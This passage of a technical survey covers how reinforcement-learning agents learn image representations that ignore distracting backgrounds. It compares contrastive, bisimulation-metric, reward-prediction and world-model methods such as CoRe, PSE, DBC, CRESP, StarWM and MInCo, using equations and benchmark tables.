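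Srivastava and colleagues developed a similar agent, CoRe. Its recurrent network predicts an encoding of the next image, and InfoNCE compares this prediction with the encodings of all the images in a batch of 32 sequences of 32 steps. Many negatives therefore come from the same episode as the anchor, with a similar background but a slightly different pose. The encoder has to record the pose to tell these images apart. CoRe also predicts the reward and the action between successive states, and SAC's critic also trains the encoder.

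The next table gives mean returns after 500,000 steps over six tasks at the medium setting of the Distracting Control Suite, which has moving backgrounds and cameras and changing colours. All agents used augmentation.

| Agent | Recurrent | Predicts the next state | Extra loss on images | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with RAD | No | No | None | 89 |
| CURL | No | No | Contrastive | 223 |
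| Recurrent SAC | Yes | No | None | 198 |
| Recurrent CURL | Yes | No | Contrastive | 232 |
| Recurrent SAC with dynamics | Yes | Yes | None | 244 |
| Reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Redraws the image | 147 |
| CoRe | Yes | Yes | Contrastive | 480 |

Adding a contrastive loss to recurrent SAC raised its return by only 34 points, and the returns with and without the loss each had a standard error of 20. When the agent also predicted the next state, the contrastive loss raised the return from 244 to 480. The benefit therefore came from using the loss for prediction rather than from contrasting images alone. CoRe reached a return of 684 after a million steps.

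CoRe's scores also dropped when Srivastava and colleagues replaced its recurrent network with one that took three stacked frames as input, even though the batches still contained neighbouring moments. They suggest that a recurrent network changes its state only slightly at each step, so its predictions for neighbouring moments start out close together and the loss has to separate them.

### Backgrounds that change slowly

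Prediction over time works best against a distractor that changes at random. It works less well against a fixed background, because the next background is always the same as the current one. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows that an encoder can minimise its loss in this case without recording anything about the task.

They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which use self-prediction together with a safeguard against collapse. One version uses InfoNCE as the safeguard. Another, VICReg, requires each coordinate of the representation to vary across the batch and penalises correlations between coordinates. Suppose every episode has its own fixed pattern of random noise behind a moving dot. The shortcut works as follows:

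1. The encoder copies the noise n into the representation and ignores the dot, so φ(x_t) = n at every step of the episode.
2. The predictor returns its input unchanged. Since the next representation is also n, the prediction error is zero.
3. The noise differs between episodes and its values are independent, so the coordinates vary and are uncorrelated. Both VICReg penalties are zero.

The total loss is zero even though the representation contains no information about the dot. InfoNCE has the same weakness, because the positives match perfectly and the noise vectors of different episodes can spread evenly in all directions, which is the optimal arrangement when there are many negatives. The encoder is neither stable nor sufficient, since its output changes with the background but not with the task.

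Sobal and colleagues trained encoders on a million sequences of 17 images each. They froze each encoder and its predictor and tested whether a single linear layer could recover the dot's position. All the methods did well when the background noise changed at every step. Both JEPA versions failed when the noise stayed fixed within each sequence, even with settings tuned separately for every noise level. A second, motionless dot caused a similar failure. A model that reconstructed the image coped with fixed noise until the noise became much brighter than the dot.

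This experiment trained the encoders without rewards or augmented images, so it shows what the loss favours on its own. CoRe, which had other information about the task, including the reward and the action, performed better in a simulated door-opening task where colours, lighting and camera position stayed fixed within an episode but changed between episodes. Predicting the action from successive images also worked well for Sobal and colleagues in all the noise conditions. But that loss captures only what the agent controls, and it failed when the scene contained other dots that the encoder needed to record.

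Choosing negatives from the same episode removes the shortcut. In the three-candidate example, a fixed background would then appear in all the candidates, and an encoder that recorded only the background would have a loss of 1.10, the same as a collapsed encoder. Srivastava and colleagues tried this with CoRe, and it improved the scores on every task except reacher. The arm's target in reacher stays in one place for the whole episode, so recording it no longer lowered the contrastive loss. The choice of negatives cannot separate a constant background from a constant goal, because the loss treats both the same way and only the reward distinguishes them.

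Besides slowly changing features, a JEPA can keep unpredictable ones that help to predict other features. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light whose changes are unpredictable. Its colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop, so encoding it can reduce the total prediction error. In Levy's controlled experiments, JEPAs could represent an unpredictable feature better when it helped to predict others. Temporal prediction is therefore less of a threat to sufficiency than it first appears, but this effect doesn't stop a JEPA from encoding a distractor video whose frames predict each other.

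### Matching states by the best behaviour

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) chooses positive pairs from different scenes. Two images form a positive pair if the agent should act the same way in both, now and in the future. For example, two images of a walker at the same point in its stride, each in front of a different video, would be a positive pair even though they share no background.

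The method, policy similarity embeddings (PSE), starts from a distance between states. For deterministic dynamics and continuous actions it is

d(x, y) = ‖π∗(x) − π∗(y)‖₁ + γ d(x′, y′)

where π∗ is the best policy in each scene and x′ and y′ are the states that follow. If the best actions differ by 0.1 now and never again, the distance is 0.1. If they differ by 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, it is 10. A similarity Γ = exp(−d/β) converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1, with β setting the scale.

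For each anchor y from one scene, the positive x₊ is the most similar state on a path through another scene. The remaining states x_i on that path are negatives. The loss is InfoNCE with weights:

−log [ Γ(x₊, y) exp(s₊) / ( Γ(x₊, y) exp(s₊) + Σ_i (1 − Γ(x_i, y)) exp(s_i) ) ]

A negative that requires exactly the same behaviour as the anchor has Γ = 1 and a weight of zero, so the loss does not push it away. CURL lacks this weighting, so it pushes apart any two images from different moments, even when they show the same pose.

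Agarwal and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a simple game where a block has to jump over an obstacle. They trained agents on 18 of 286 layouts, which differed in floor height and obstacle position. An agent with random convolution solved 51% of the test layouts, and adding PSE raised this to 87%. When they kept the same distance metric but trained the encoder to reproduce it directly, without a contrastive loss, the agent solved only 17.5%.

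In another version, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Random convolution worsened transfer because it taught the encoder to ignore colour. PSE still helped because red and green obstacles require different actions, so it never matches them closely.

For the Distracting Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues trained on two background videos and tested on 30 others. The best policies were unknown, so they trained DrQ for 500,000 steps and used its policies to compute the distances for PSE. For a fair comparison, they started two agents from those policies and trained each for another 500,000 steps, one with DrQ alone and one with DrQ and PSE. The mean return over six tasks was 679 without PSE and 739 with it. Both agents used the same crops, so the improvement came from the added loss.

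Srivastava and colleagues later compared three contrastive agents on the same 30 test videos. The table averages their six tasks after 500,000 steps.

| Agent | Trained on 2 videos | Trained on 60 videos |
|---|---|---|
| CURL | 593 | 525 |
| DrQ with PSE | 734 | 719 |
| CoRe | 665 | 855 |

The figures for PSE leave out the extra training that its distances require. More videos helped CoRe greatly but did not help CURL or PSE. CURL may not have benefited because more varied backgrounds are more useful for telling images apart, which strengthens the incentive to encode them. PSE remained the best of the three on reacher, with 955 and 943 against CoRe's 610 and 843. The best action in reacher depends on the target, so two states match closely only if their targets require the same movements.

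PSE has a different weakness, which is that its distance ignores reward. Two states with the same best actions can match perfectly even if one is worth far more. The distance therefore protects π∗-sufficiency but not Q∗-sufficiency, and the critic has to preserve any further information it needs. The distances also depend on having a reasonably good policy before the encoder is robust. This requirement was mild in the jumping game, where PSE still worked when the policy used for the distances took the wrong action 40% of the time, but harmed transfer when that policy was completely random.

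### Contrastive losses compared with augmentation alone

In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) tested whether contrastive and similar losses help when every agent has the same data and augmentation. They added various losses to SAC, including CURL's contrastive loss, losses that match representations without negatives, image reconstruction, and predictions of actions and rewards. They ran each agent with ten seeds on six clean DeepMind Control tasks for 100,000 steps.

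Eleven of the 19 approaches did not improve on SAC with ordinary crops, and some performed worse than SAC with no augmentation. None of the individual losses or hand-made combinations beat RAD or DrQ. Li and colleagues also searched automatically for the best weighted mixture of losses, which scored slightly above RAD but below DrQ.

In other tests, a real robot arm that had to reach for an object learned nothing useful without augmentation, and crops alone beat both CURL and a mixture from the search. On seven Atari games, however, the augmentation hurt performance, and only reconstruction significantly improved results. On cheetah-run, scores rose and then fell as the crops became stronger, so a poorly chosen crop can make an extra loss look more useful than it is.

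These experiments measured how fast agents learn in an unchanged scene and did not test new backgrounds, where a more stable encoder should matter most. The 2021 experiments with distractors had more mixed results. CURL's loss added little to a recurrent agent that already used augmentation, which agrees with Li and colleagues. In CoRe, an agent with contrastive prediction earned nearly twice the return of a similar agent without it, and PSE outperformed DrQ when both used the same crops and pretraining. In both CoRe and PSE, the positives differ in more than crop position, so the loss supplies information about the distractor that cropping does not.

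## Grouping observations by reward and future behaviour

PSE compares two images by the best actions in them and ignores reward. Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of concurrent computer systems, treats two images as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent futures. A video behind the walker doesn't change the rewards or the futures, so an encoder that gave equivalent images the same vector would ignore the video without needing any altered images. The training methods built on this idea all approximate the bisimulation distance, and a large study in 2025 found little benefit from the approximations.

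### The bisimulation metric

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) defines two images as equivalent if, for every action, they have the same reward and the same probability of leading into each group of equivalent images. Because those groups are defined by the same conditions, a difference in reward ten steps later is enough to put two images in different groups.

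This relation is all-or-nothing. A reward difference of 0.001 separates two images as completely as a difference of 1. The bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

d(x₁, x₂) = max_a [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ W( P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a) ) ]

Here R(x, a) is the expected reward and P(· | x, a) is the distribution of next images. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average d that can be achieved by pairing the possible next images of x₁ with those of x₂. Since d appears on both sides, the calculation starts with a distance of zero between all images and uses each round's distances to compute the next round's. The discount factor γ makes the distances converge.

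If two images show the walker in the same pose, one in front of a beach and one in front of a forest, every action earns the same reward in both, so the reward term is zero. The second term, W, can pair each possible next image at the beach with the forest image that shows the same next pose. The previous round gave each of these pairs a distance of zero, so W is also zero, and the distance stays at zero in every round. Luo and colleagues use this argument to prove that the metric does not depend on the exogenous state in any EX-BMDP.

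Suppose that every action earns a reward of 0.9 in an image of an upright walker and 0.1 in an image of a fallen one. If both walkers reached the same pose at the next step, the distance between the images would be 0.8. If the reward difference lasted forever, the distance would be 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80 for γ = 0.99. The largest possible distance for this γ is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

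The difference in optimal value between two images is at most d, and so is the difference in Q∗ for each action. An encoder whose distances equalled d would therefore be Q∗-sufficient as well as stable. It could merge two different poses only if they had the same rewards and future behaviour.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the encoder is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues rescale the metric, using a weight c of at least γ, so that it runs from 0 to 1 for rewards in that range. If the agent groups images within a distance ε and the encoder's distances are wrong by up to L, the error in the optimal value is at most

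2(ε + L) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − c) ]

For γ = c = 0.99, this bound is 20,000(ε + L). The maximum discounted return is 100, so the bound is informative only if the combined error ε + L is below 0.005, or half a per cent of the metric's range.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The exact metric is impractical for a simulated robot because the maximum covers infinitely many joint torques and the Wasserstein distance takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems in Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). DBC compares only the actions the agent took, so its metric depends on the policy. It also assumes the next representation has a Gaussian distribution, because a version of the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians has a simple formula.

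DBC shuffles a batch of stored transitions to form pairs, and trains the encoder φ to reduce

( ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x_j)‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

The first term sums the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates. P̂_i is a learned model's prediction of the next representation, given φ(x_i) and the action a_i. If the predictions have means μ and standard deviations σ, then W₂ = √( ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖² ). The loss is zero when the distance between the vectors equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next vectors. SAC's critic also trains the encoder.

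This loss may remove a predictable background slowly. Suppose the encoder places the beach and forest images 2 apart, and the model predicts that their next representations will also be 2 apart because each scene continues. With equal rewards, the target distance is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, only 1% less than the current distance. At that rate, halving the distance takes 69 rounds of updating the encoder and the model. If the background changed at random, the current scene would not help predict the next one, and the target would fall to zero at once.

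Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine DeepMind Control tasks. SLAC, an agent that learns by reconstructing images, generally did best against plain backgrounds. DBC maintained its performance when coloured circles drifted behind the robot. With natural videos as the background, it did substantially better than the other agents, which included versions of DBC with a reconstruction or contrastive loss in place of the bisimulation loss.

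For the transfer test, they trained DBC with the drifting circles in the background and tested it with natural videos there instead. They compared the results with training directly on natural videos and concluded that DBC learns to ignore the background whatever it contains. The test compared only these two training conditions, so it does not show how much the bisimulation loss contributed to the transfer.

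In a driving simulator, where the agent had to follow a highway among 20 other vehicles, DBC travelled 179 metres on average. Plain SAC averaged 123 metres, and DeepMDP, a simpler method without a metric loss, averaged 107 metres. DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's. Each method had only three seeds.

### DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP

Later methods change how DBC measures distance. DBC-normed limits the length of each representation so that the distance between two vectors cannot exceed the metric's maximum. Luo and colleagues describe three other methods that change more of the calculation.

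MICo needs no model of the next representation. It draws a next image independently for each member of the pair and uses the distance between the two. This takes little compute, but it can place a state at a positive distance from itself. If a state leads with equal probability to one of two poses that are 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and itself is zero. But two independent draws land on different poses half the time, so MICo's average distance is 0.5.

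SimSR also compares samples, but draws them from a learned model. It scales every representation to length 1 and measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This distance never exceeds 2, while the upright and fallen walkers in the earlier example were 80 apart. SimSR therefore cannot always reproduce the metric that motivates it.

RAP corrects the reward term. Suppose two images show the same state, and the policy's random action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected rewards are equal, but |r_i − r_j| averages 0.5, so DBC's loss pushes the images apart. RAP uses the identity

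(difference in expected reward)² = average of (r_i − r_j)² − variance of r_i − variance of r_j

In this example, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. RAP trains an additional network to estimate the variances.

### How the approximations lose the guarantee

The proof that the background does not affect the metric no longer holds when the agent's own policy replaces the maximum over actions. Luo and colleagues show that the policy-dependent metric still gives two images of the same state a distance of zero if the policy acts identically in both. Otherwise the distance can be positive, even if the policy is optimal.

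For example, suppose the walker has two equally good actions in some pose. One earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and the other earns nothing now and 1/0.99 at the next step. With γ = 0.99, both are worth 1. An optimal policy could choose the first action when the background is a beach and the second when it is a forest. The immediate rewards then differ by 1, so the metric places the two images at least 1 apart although they show the same state. The guarantee is circular because it requires a policy that already ignores the background.

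Training introduces further errors. The metric describes the current policy, but the stored rewards come from older versions of it. The learned model's predictions are also imperfect, and the encoder has to minimize both the critic's loss and the metric loss.

### The two losses of DeepMDP

DeepMDP, which dates from 2019, turns the two conditions of bisimulation into predictions instead of distances. The reward-prediction loss trains a network R̂ to predict the reward from the representation and the action:

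( R̂(φ(x), a) − r )²

The self-prediction loss trains a model P̂ to give a high probability to the next representation:

−log P̂( φ̄(x′) | φ(x), a )

The bar means that gradients from this loss do not pass through the target φ̄(x′). In the version Luo and colleagues tested, a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target.

The oracle encoder, which keeps only the task-relevant state, satisfies both conditions, but so does an encoder that outputs the raw image. The conditions therefore require sufficiency but not stability. Like TPC's loss, self-prediction discourages the encoder from recording random changes but does little to make it discard a video whose frames are predictable from one another. In theory, a metric loss could make the encoder discard such a video by training it to reduce the distance between images of the same state to zero.

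DBC, DBC-normed and RAP include both of DeepMDP's losses, and SimSR includes self-prediction, so a good return for one of these methods does not show that its metric loss helped.

### The 2025 audit

Luo and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing SAC, DeepMDP and the five metric methods on 370 combinations of task and distractor. In 230 of them, the agent received the true state mixed with random numbers. The other 140 used images with photographs, driving videos or random noise in the background, and 56 of these tested the agents on unseen backgrounds. Agents trained for about two million steps, with 12 seeds for each state combination and five for each image combination.

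The table averages their reported returns over 14 image-based tasks. Agents trained and tested on the same backgrounds.

| Method | Metric loss | Plain | Greyscale video | Colour video | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | No | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | Yes | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | Yes | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
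| SimSR | Yes | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |
| RAP | Yes | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |

DBC had the lowest average in every column. SAC, with no additional loss, stayed close to most of the metric methods and beat DBC and DBC-normed by a wide margin when a video was playing. SAC scored only 21 points lower with greyscale video than with a plain background. Earlier papers on metric methods mostly used greyscale videos as distractors, so much of the evidence for these methods came from a test on which SAC scores almost as well as it does on a clean scene.

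MICo and RAP did better than SAC on average, but the metric loss may not explain RAP's results. RAP's published settings multiply the term for the angle between two vectors by one millionth, which Luo and colleagues say "almost disables metric learning". RAP's lead with greyscale video depends on one task, reacher-easy, where it scored 972 and the next-best method scored 314. Without that task, MICo would lead by 747 to 707. Scores varied widely between seeds, with 95% intervals of several hundred points on some tasks.

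SAC lost little return with unseen greyscale videos, and both SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive. SAC lost more with unseen colour videos. All the methods transferred poorly after training in front of one fixed photograph.

### The denoising factor

Return alone cannot show whether a metric loss made the encoder more stable, so Luo and colleagues also measured the representation directly. For each observation, they sampled 16 others with the same task-relevant state but a different distractor, and 16 from random moments. Pos is the average distance between representations in the same-state pairs, and Neg is the average distance in the random pairs. The denoising factor is

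DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If same-state pairs are 0.2 apart and random pairs are 0.8 apart, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. The oracle encoder scores 1 because its same-state pairs are zero apart. An encoder that recorded only the video frame would score about 0, since both kinds of pair would be equally far apart on average. Multiplying every representation by ten does not change the score, so the score is easier to compare between encoders than the raw representation deviation.

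A high denoising factor does not mean that a representation is sufficient. An encoder that outputs 1 for an upright walker and 0 for a fallen one would get the maximum score of 1, but it would discard nearly everything the policy needs to walk. If the encoder collapses completely, giving the same output for every observation, the score is 0/0 and therefore undefined. The score also depends on which states the agent visits, and agents trained by different methods visit different states.

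### Normalisation and the isolated encoder

In the state-based tests, SimSR had the highest returns and denoising factors. Unlike most of the other methods in these tests, it also normalises its representations. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread before applying learned adjustments. The table gives the mean return over six tasks in which the agent received the true state and 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8.

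| Method | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

Adding layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's return and brought it level with SimSR, although DeepMDP has no metric loss. SimSR's returns fell when Luo and colleagues removed its self-prediction loss. Normalisation and self-prediction therefore seem to account for most of SimSR's advantage. In the image-based tests, the encoders already had some form of normalisation, and removing layer normalisation substantially reduced returns for all the methods.

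The most direct test of the metric losses used an isolated encoder. A SAC agent with its own encoder collected data, and a second encoder trained on that data using only a metric loss. The second encoder never influenced the agent's actions, so the data for each metric loss came from the same kind of agent. Luo and colleagues then repeated the procedure with DeepMDP's losses in place of the metric loss.

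On the six state-based tasks, the metric losses produced some denoising, but generally less than self-prediction alone. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalisation substantially improved the denoising factor of encoders trained by self-prediction, but only slightly improved that of encoders trained by metric losses. Adding a metric loss to an encoder with both layer normalisation and self-prediction generally gave no further benefit. MICo's score stayed low, as expected from its positive distance between identical states.

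These tasks favour self-prediction because their distractors are random numbers, redrawn at every step. The result may not hold for videos, whose frames are easier to predict. In the image-based tests with colour video, DeepMDP scored 560 and MICo scored 695, although MICo has no self-prediction loss. This does not show that the metric loss caused MICo's higher score, because the two agents differ in other ways and SAC also did better than DeepMDP.

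Luo and colleagues mostly kept the published settings, which researchers had tuned for images with plain or greyscale backgrounds, so some metric methods might do better on the state-based tasks with new settings. The metric methods also take longer to train. On images, a DBC update takes about twice as long as a SAC update, while a DeepMDP update takes 1.44 times as long.

### Reward and transition prediction without a metric

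Four years earlier, *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* had also questioned the need for a metric loss. Its baseline adds two losses to SAC and uses no augmentation, contrastive loss or reconstruction:

( φ(x′) − P̂(φ(x), a) )² + ( r − R̂(P̂(φ(x), a)) )²

The first term trains P̂ to predict the next representation, and the second trains R̂ to predict the reward from that prediction. On six DeepMind Control tasks with driving videos in the background, the baseline did better than DBC and nearly as well as it did without the videos. This agrees with the 2025 audit, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the metric loss, because the DBC scores came from its original publication and DBC's model predicts a distribution instead of a single vector.

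Removing reward prediction caused the representation to collapse, which transition prediction alone does not prevent. The critic's loss did not prevent the collapse either, perhaps because value estimates are unreliable early in training. Removing transition prediction reduced returns only slightly.

The audit found almost the reverse: self-prediction provided most of the benefit, and reward prediction added little. Several differences could explain this. The audit used random numbers instead of videos, took its prediction targets from a slowly updated encoder, and measured the isolated encoders by their denoising factor, which can be high even after partial collapse.

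Reward prediction can also discard information the agent needs. In a locomotion task, the reward may depend only on the movement of the body's centre of mass, but the best action depends on every joint. When a single linear layer predicted the reward, returns fell significantly. The paper suggests that a linear predictor forces the representation to keep little beyond the reward, whereas a deeper predictor can extract the reward from a richer representation.

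### Predicting a sequence of rewards

*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that predicting the next observation encourages the encoder to keep the background, because the next observation depends on the next video frame as well as the task state. Their method, CRESP, predicts only the rewards that follow a given sequence of actions. If the actions are fixed in advance, two images of the same state lead to the same distribution of rewards, whatever the background. This removes the circularity in DBC's metric, where a policy that reacts to the background can make equivalent images appear different.

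CRESP predicts the whole distribution of the next T rewards instead of only their average. It represents the distribution by its characteristic function, the average of exp(i⟨ω, r⟩), where i is the imaginary unit, r is the list of rewards, ω is a list of random numbers and ⟨ω, r⟩ = Σ γᵗ ω_t r_t. For many random choices of ω, a network predicts the cosine and sine of ⟨ω, r⟩ from the representation, the actions and ω. CRESP trains the encoder to minimise the squared error of these predictions.

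If a representation determines the distribution of the next T rewards for every action sequence, an agent using it can lose at most 2γᵀ r̄ / (1 − γ) in optimal value, where r̄ is the largest absolute reward. CRESP uses T = 5. For γ = 0.99 and r̄ = 1, the bound is 190, more than the maximum return of 100. Lowering the bound to 1 would require predicting about 527 rewards. The theorem therefore gives little support for the short sequences used in practice. Wang and colleagues found that long sequences worked worse, probably because their rewards vary too much.

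They trained agents in one, two or three environments, each with its own distractors, and tested them with unseen distractors. The table gives mean returns over six tasks of the Distracting Control Suite after 500,000 steps. CRESP-T is a later version of CRESP that uses a transformer.

| Method | New backgrounds: 1 training environment | 2 | 3 | New colours: 1 training environment | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
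| CRESP | 439 | 649 | 674 | 444 | 526 | 455 |
| CRESP-T | 454 | 680 | 672 | 461 | 560 | 544 |
| DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 | 402 | 350 | 378 |
| CURL | 467 | 533 | 542 | 266 | 361 | 317 |
| DBC | – | 186 | – | – | 137 | – |

CRESP improved on DrQ in five of the six settings, the exception being when agents trained with a single background. CRESP takes its encoder network and random crops from DrQ, so comparing it with DrQ is more informative than comparing it with DBC, whose algorithm does not use crops.

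A better-controlled test compared several losses on cartpole-swingup and cheetah-run, using the same batch size and predictor network for each loss and three seeds per task. Predicting rewards directly gave better transfer than a contrastive loss on future representations or a combination of the two. Adding a bisimulation loss to the combination gave the lowest returns, and CRESP gave the highest.

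Wang and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which of 20 unseen backgrounds was behind the robot, using only the representation. This was hardest with CRESP's representations. Encoders trained to predict the rewards directly kept almost as much information about the background as those trained to predict future representations. An encoder does not need background information to predict rewards that do not depend on the background, but training it to predict them does not penalise keeping that information.

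### The theory and its approximations

The exact metric's guarantee is a theorem, and these experiments do not contradict it because none of the methods computes the exact metric. The audit is evidence against the approximate losses, which added little to self-prediction with layer normalisation, at least for random distractors. The older evidence for DBC is weak because it came mainly from complete agents tested with greyscale videos.

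Better optimisation alone would not fix every approximation. MICo can assign a positive distance to identical states, SimSR's distance has too small a range, and DBC's metric can depend on the background whenever the policy does. VIBES, a 2026 method from Freed and colleagues, targets the bisimulation relation instead of the metric.

Researchers could compute the exact metric in a small simulated task with a finite number of states. They could then train one encoder to match it and another with DBC's loss, and test both under the same new backgrounds. If the first encoder transferred much better, the approximation would be the cause of DBC's weaker transfer. If neither beat self-prediction, even the exact metric would have little practical advantage in that task.

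## World models that do not reconstruct the background

A model-based agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action, and then trains its policy on the model's predictions. Dreamer, the best-known family of such agents, learns its world model by reconstructing the camera image. Its representation therefore has to encode the background along with everything else in the image, which makes moving backgrounds especially harmful. Later methods give the background a separate representation, stop reconstructing the image, or keep only what the agent's actions influence.

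### How Dreamer learns

At each step, Dreamer computes a latent vector z_t that summarises the current image x_t and what came before it. Two networks estimate this vector. The prior predicts z_t from the previous vector and action, without seeing the new image. The posterior also receives the encoder's output for x_t. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, give an objective for Dreamer that is equivalent to minimising this loss at each step:

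−log p(x_t | z_t) − log p(r_t | z_t) + β · KL( posterior ‖ prior )

The first term trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from z_t, and the second trains a network to predict the reward. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It trains the prior to match the posterior and discourages the posterior from adding information that the prior could not predict.

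The policy learns from imagined sequences. Starting from the latent vectors of real images, the prior generates a short sequence of future vectors, and an actor and critic train on the predicted rewards. When the agent acts in the real scene, it uses the posterior.

### Why a moving background takes up capacity

A plain background looks the same in every image, so Dreamer's decoder can store it in its weights and z_t need not encode it. When a video plays behind the walker, the decoder can reconstruct the scene only if z_t identifies the current video frame.

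The reconstruction loss sums the error over all pixels, so large areas dominate it. Suppose the walker covers 5% of a 64-by-64 image, or about 205 pixels, and a background video covers the other 3,891. Reducing the squared error by 0.01 per background pixel lowers the loss by 39. Removing a squared error of 0.1 from every walker pixel lowers it by only 20.5, even though only the walker matters for the task.

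Freed and colleagues identify another reason Dreamer encodes the background. Its decoder receives only z_t, so z_t must carry any information from earlier images that helps reconstruct the current one, including which video is playing and how far it has advanced.

Sun and colleagues argue that two terms in Dreamer's objective also work against each other. The reconstruction term increases the information that z_t holds about the image, while the KL term reduces the information that z_t adds to the previous vector and action. In a plain scene, most changes in the image follow from the action, so the prior can predict them and both terms can be small. A background video adds changes that the action does not explain.

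To test this, Sun and colleagues compared the gradients that the two terms send to the encoder on walker-walk with video backgrounds. For Dreamer and three other agents that reconstruct images, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction less than half the time. This is weak evidence, because the gradients of a sum of losses cancel at its minimum, so some opposition should appear in a plain scene too. They did not report the measurement for a plain scene.

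In one set of experiments, replacing the plain background with natural videos reduced Dreamer's mean return over six tasks from 809 to 255. Its return fell from 746 to 100 on cheetah-run, from 959 to 493 on walker-stand, and from 895 to 24 on hopper-stand, where a one-legged robot has to stay upright.

In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in DreamerV3's latent vectors. Their test had no useful reward. A geometric shape appeared at a random position in front of a random video frame, and the actions changed its colour, shape and size. Separate networks, trained to read these properties from the vectors, identified the shape in 69% of cases from the current vector but in only 29% after 15 imagined steps, when guessing would give 25%. The vectors recorded the random position almost perfectly, although it did not help predict the future. DreamerV3 kept the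 colour throughout, so the clutter did not affect all properties equally.

### Separate representations for task and background

One remedy is to reconstruct the background but keep that part of the representation out of the policy's input. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), from 2021, learns one latent vector for the task and another for the distractor, using reward prediction to determine what counts as task information. It reconstructs the image from both vectors but gives the policy only the task vector.

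Denoised MDPs (2022) classify information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. The policy uses the information that meets both criteria. Iso-Dream, from the same year, separates controllable from uncontrollable changes by training the model to recover the agent's actions.

These designs work only if the scene matches the assumed split. According to Freed and colleagues, TIA assumes that the task and the distractor evolve independently, an assumption the TIA paper itself calls too strong. Denoised MDPs cannot cleanly separate a distractor from the task when a common cause drives both. The reconstruction loss also still trains the shared encoder, so training can favour large areas of the image over small ones that matter.

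StarWM separates the two parts by location. Its encoder produces an 8-by-8 grid of features, and an attention module selects which locations to pass to the world model. A second network handles the remaining locations, and the agent discards that network's output when it imagines the future. Both parts help reconstruct the image, but the reconstruction loss cannot change which locations the attention module selects. Two other losses train that module, a loss for predicting the action from successive images and a contrastive loss on successive moments.

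In the geometric-shape test, the shape was still readable from StarWM's latent vectors in 99.6% of cases after 15 imagined steps. Removing the attention module, the second network or the module's own losses made at least one property harder to read.

### Dropping the decoder

RePo, the method of Zhu and colleagues, removes the image decoder. It trains z_t to carry as much information as possible about the rewards and limits the information z_t takes from the images. In practice, RePo maximises log p(r_t | z_t) while keeping the average KL divergence between posterior and prior below a limit ε, which it enforces by adjusting the weight β automatically.

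Zhu and colleagues give the example of a television in the background. Suppose it shows one of 500 frames, chosen at random at every step. The prior cannot predict the frame, so recording it in the latent vector takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, per step. A latent vector that omits the television saves these bits and predicts the rewards equally well.

The pressure is much weaker if the 500 frames play in order, because recording the frame takes 9 bits once and the prior can then predict the rest. Nguyen and colleagues' contrastive agent TPC has the same weakness. But RePo still differs from Dreamer in this case, because its objective doesn't reward recording the television.

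Without a decoder, the model has less to learn from. Zhu and colleagues note that simply deleting the reconstruction loss from Dreamer works badly. They also found that RePo depends on carefully balancing the training of the prior and the posterior. When Sun and colleagues added an image loss to RePo, its returns improved.

Their method, MInCo, replaces Dreamer's reconstruction with that loss. It shifts each image in two random ways and trains the encoder to give both copies similar vectors, without using negative examples. MInCo starts with β between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and raises it during training, so that the image loss dominates first and the dynamics loss later. Another loss trains the model to predict the action from two successive images. The table shows the returns with natural videos in the background.

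| Task | Dreamer | RePo | MInCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-stand | 493 | 894 | 964 |
| Walker-walk | 588 | 891 | 957 |
| Walker-run | 171 | 470 | 601 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 587 | 736 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 156 | 653 | 803 |
| Hopper-stand | 24 | 670 | 854 |
| Mean | 255 | 694 | 819 |

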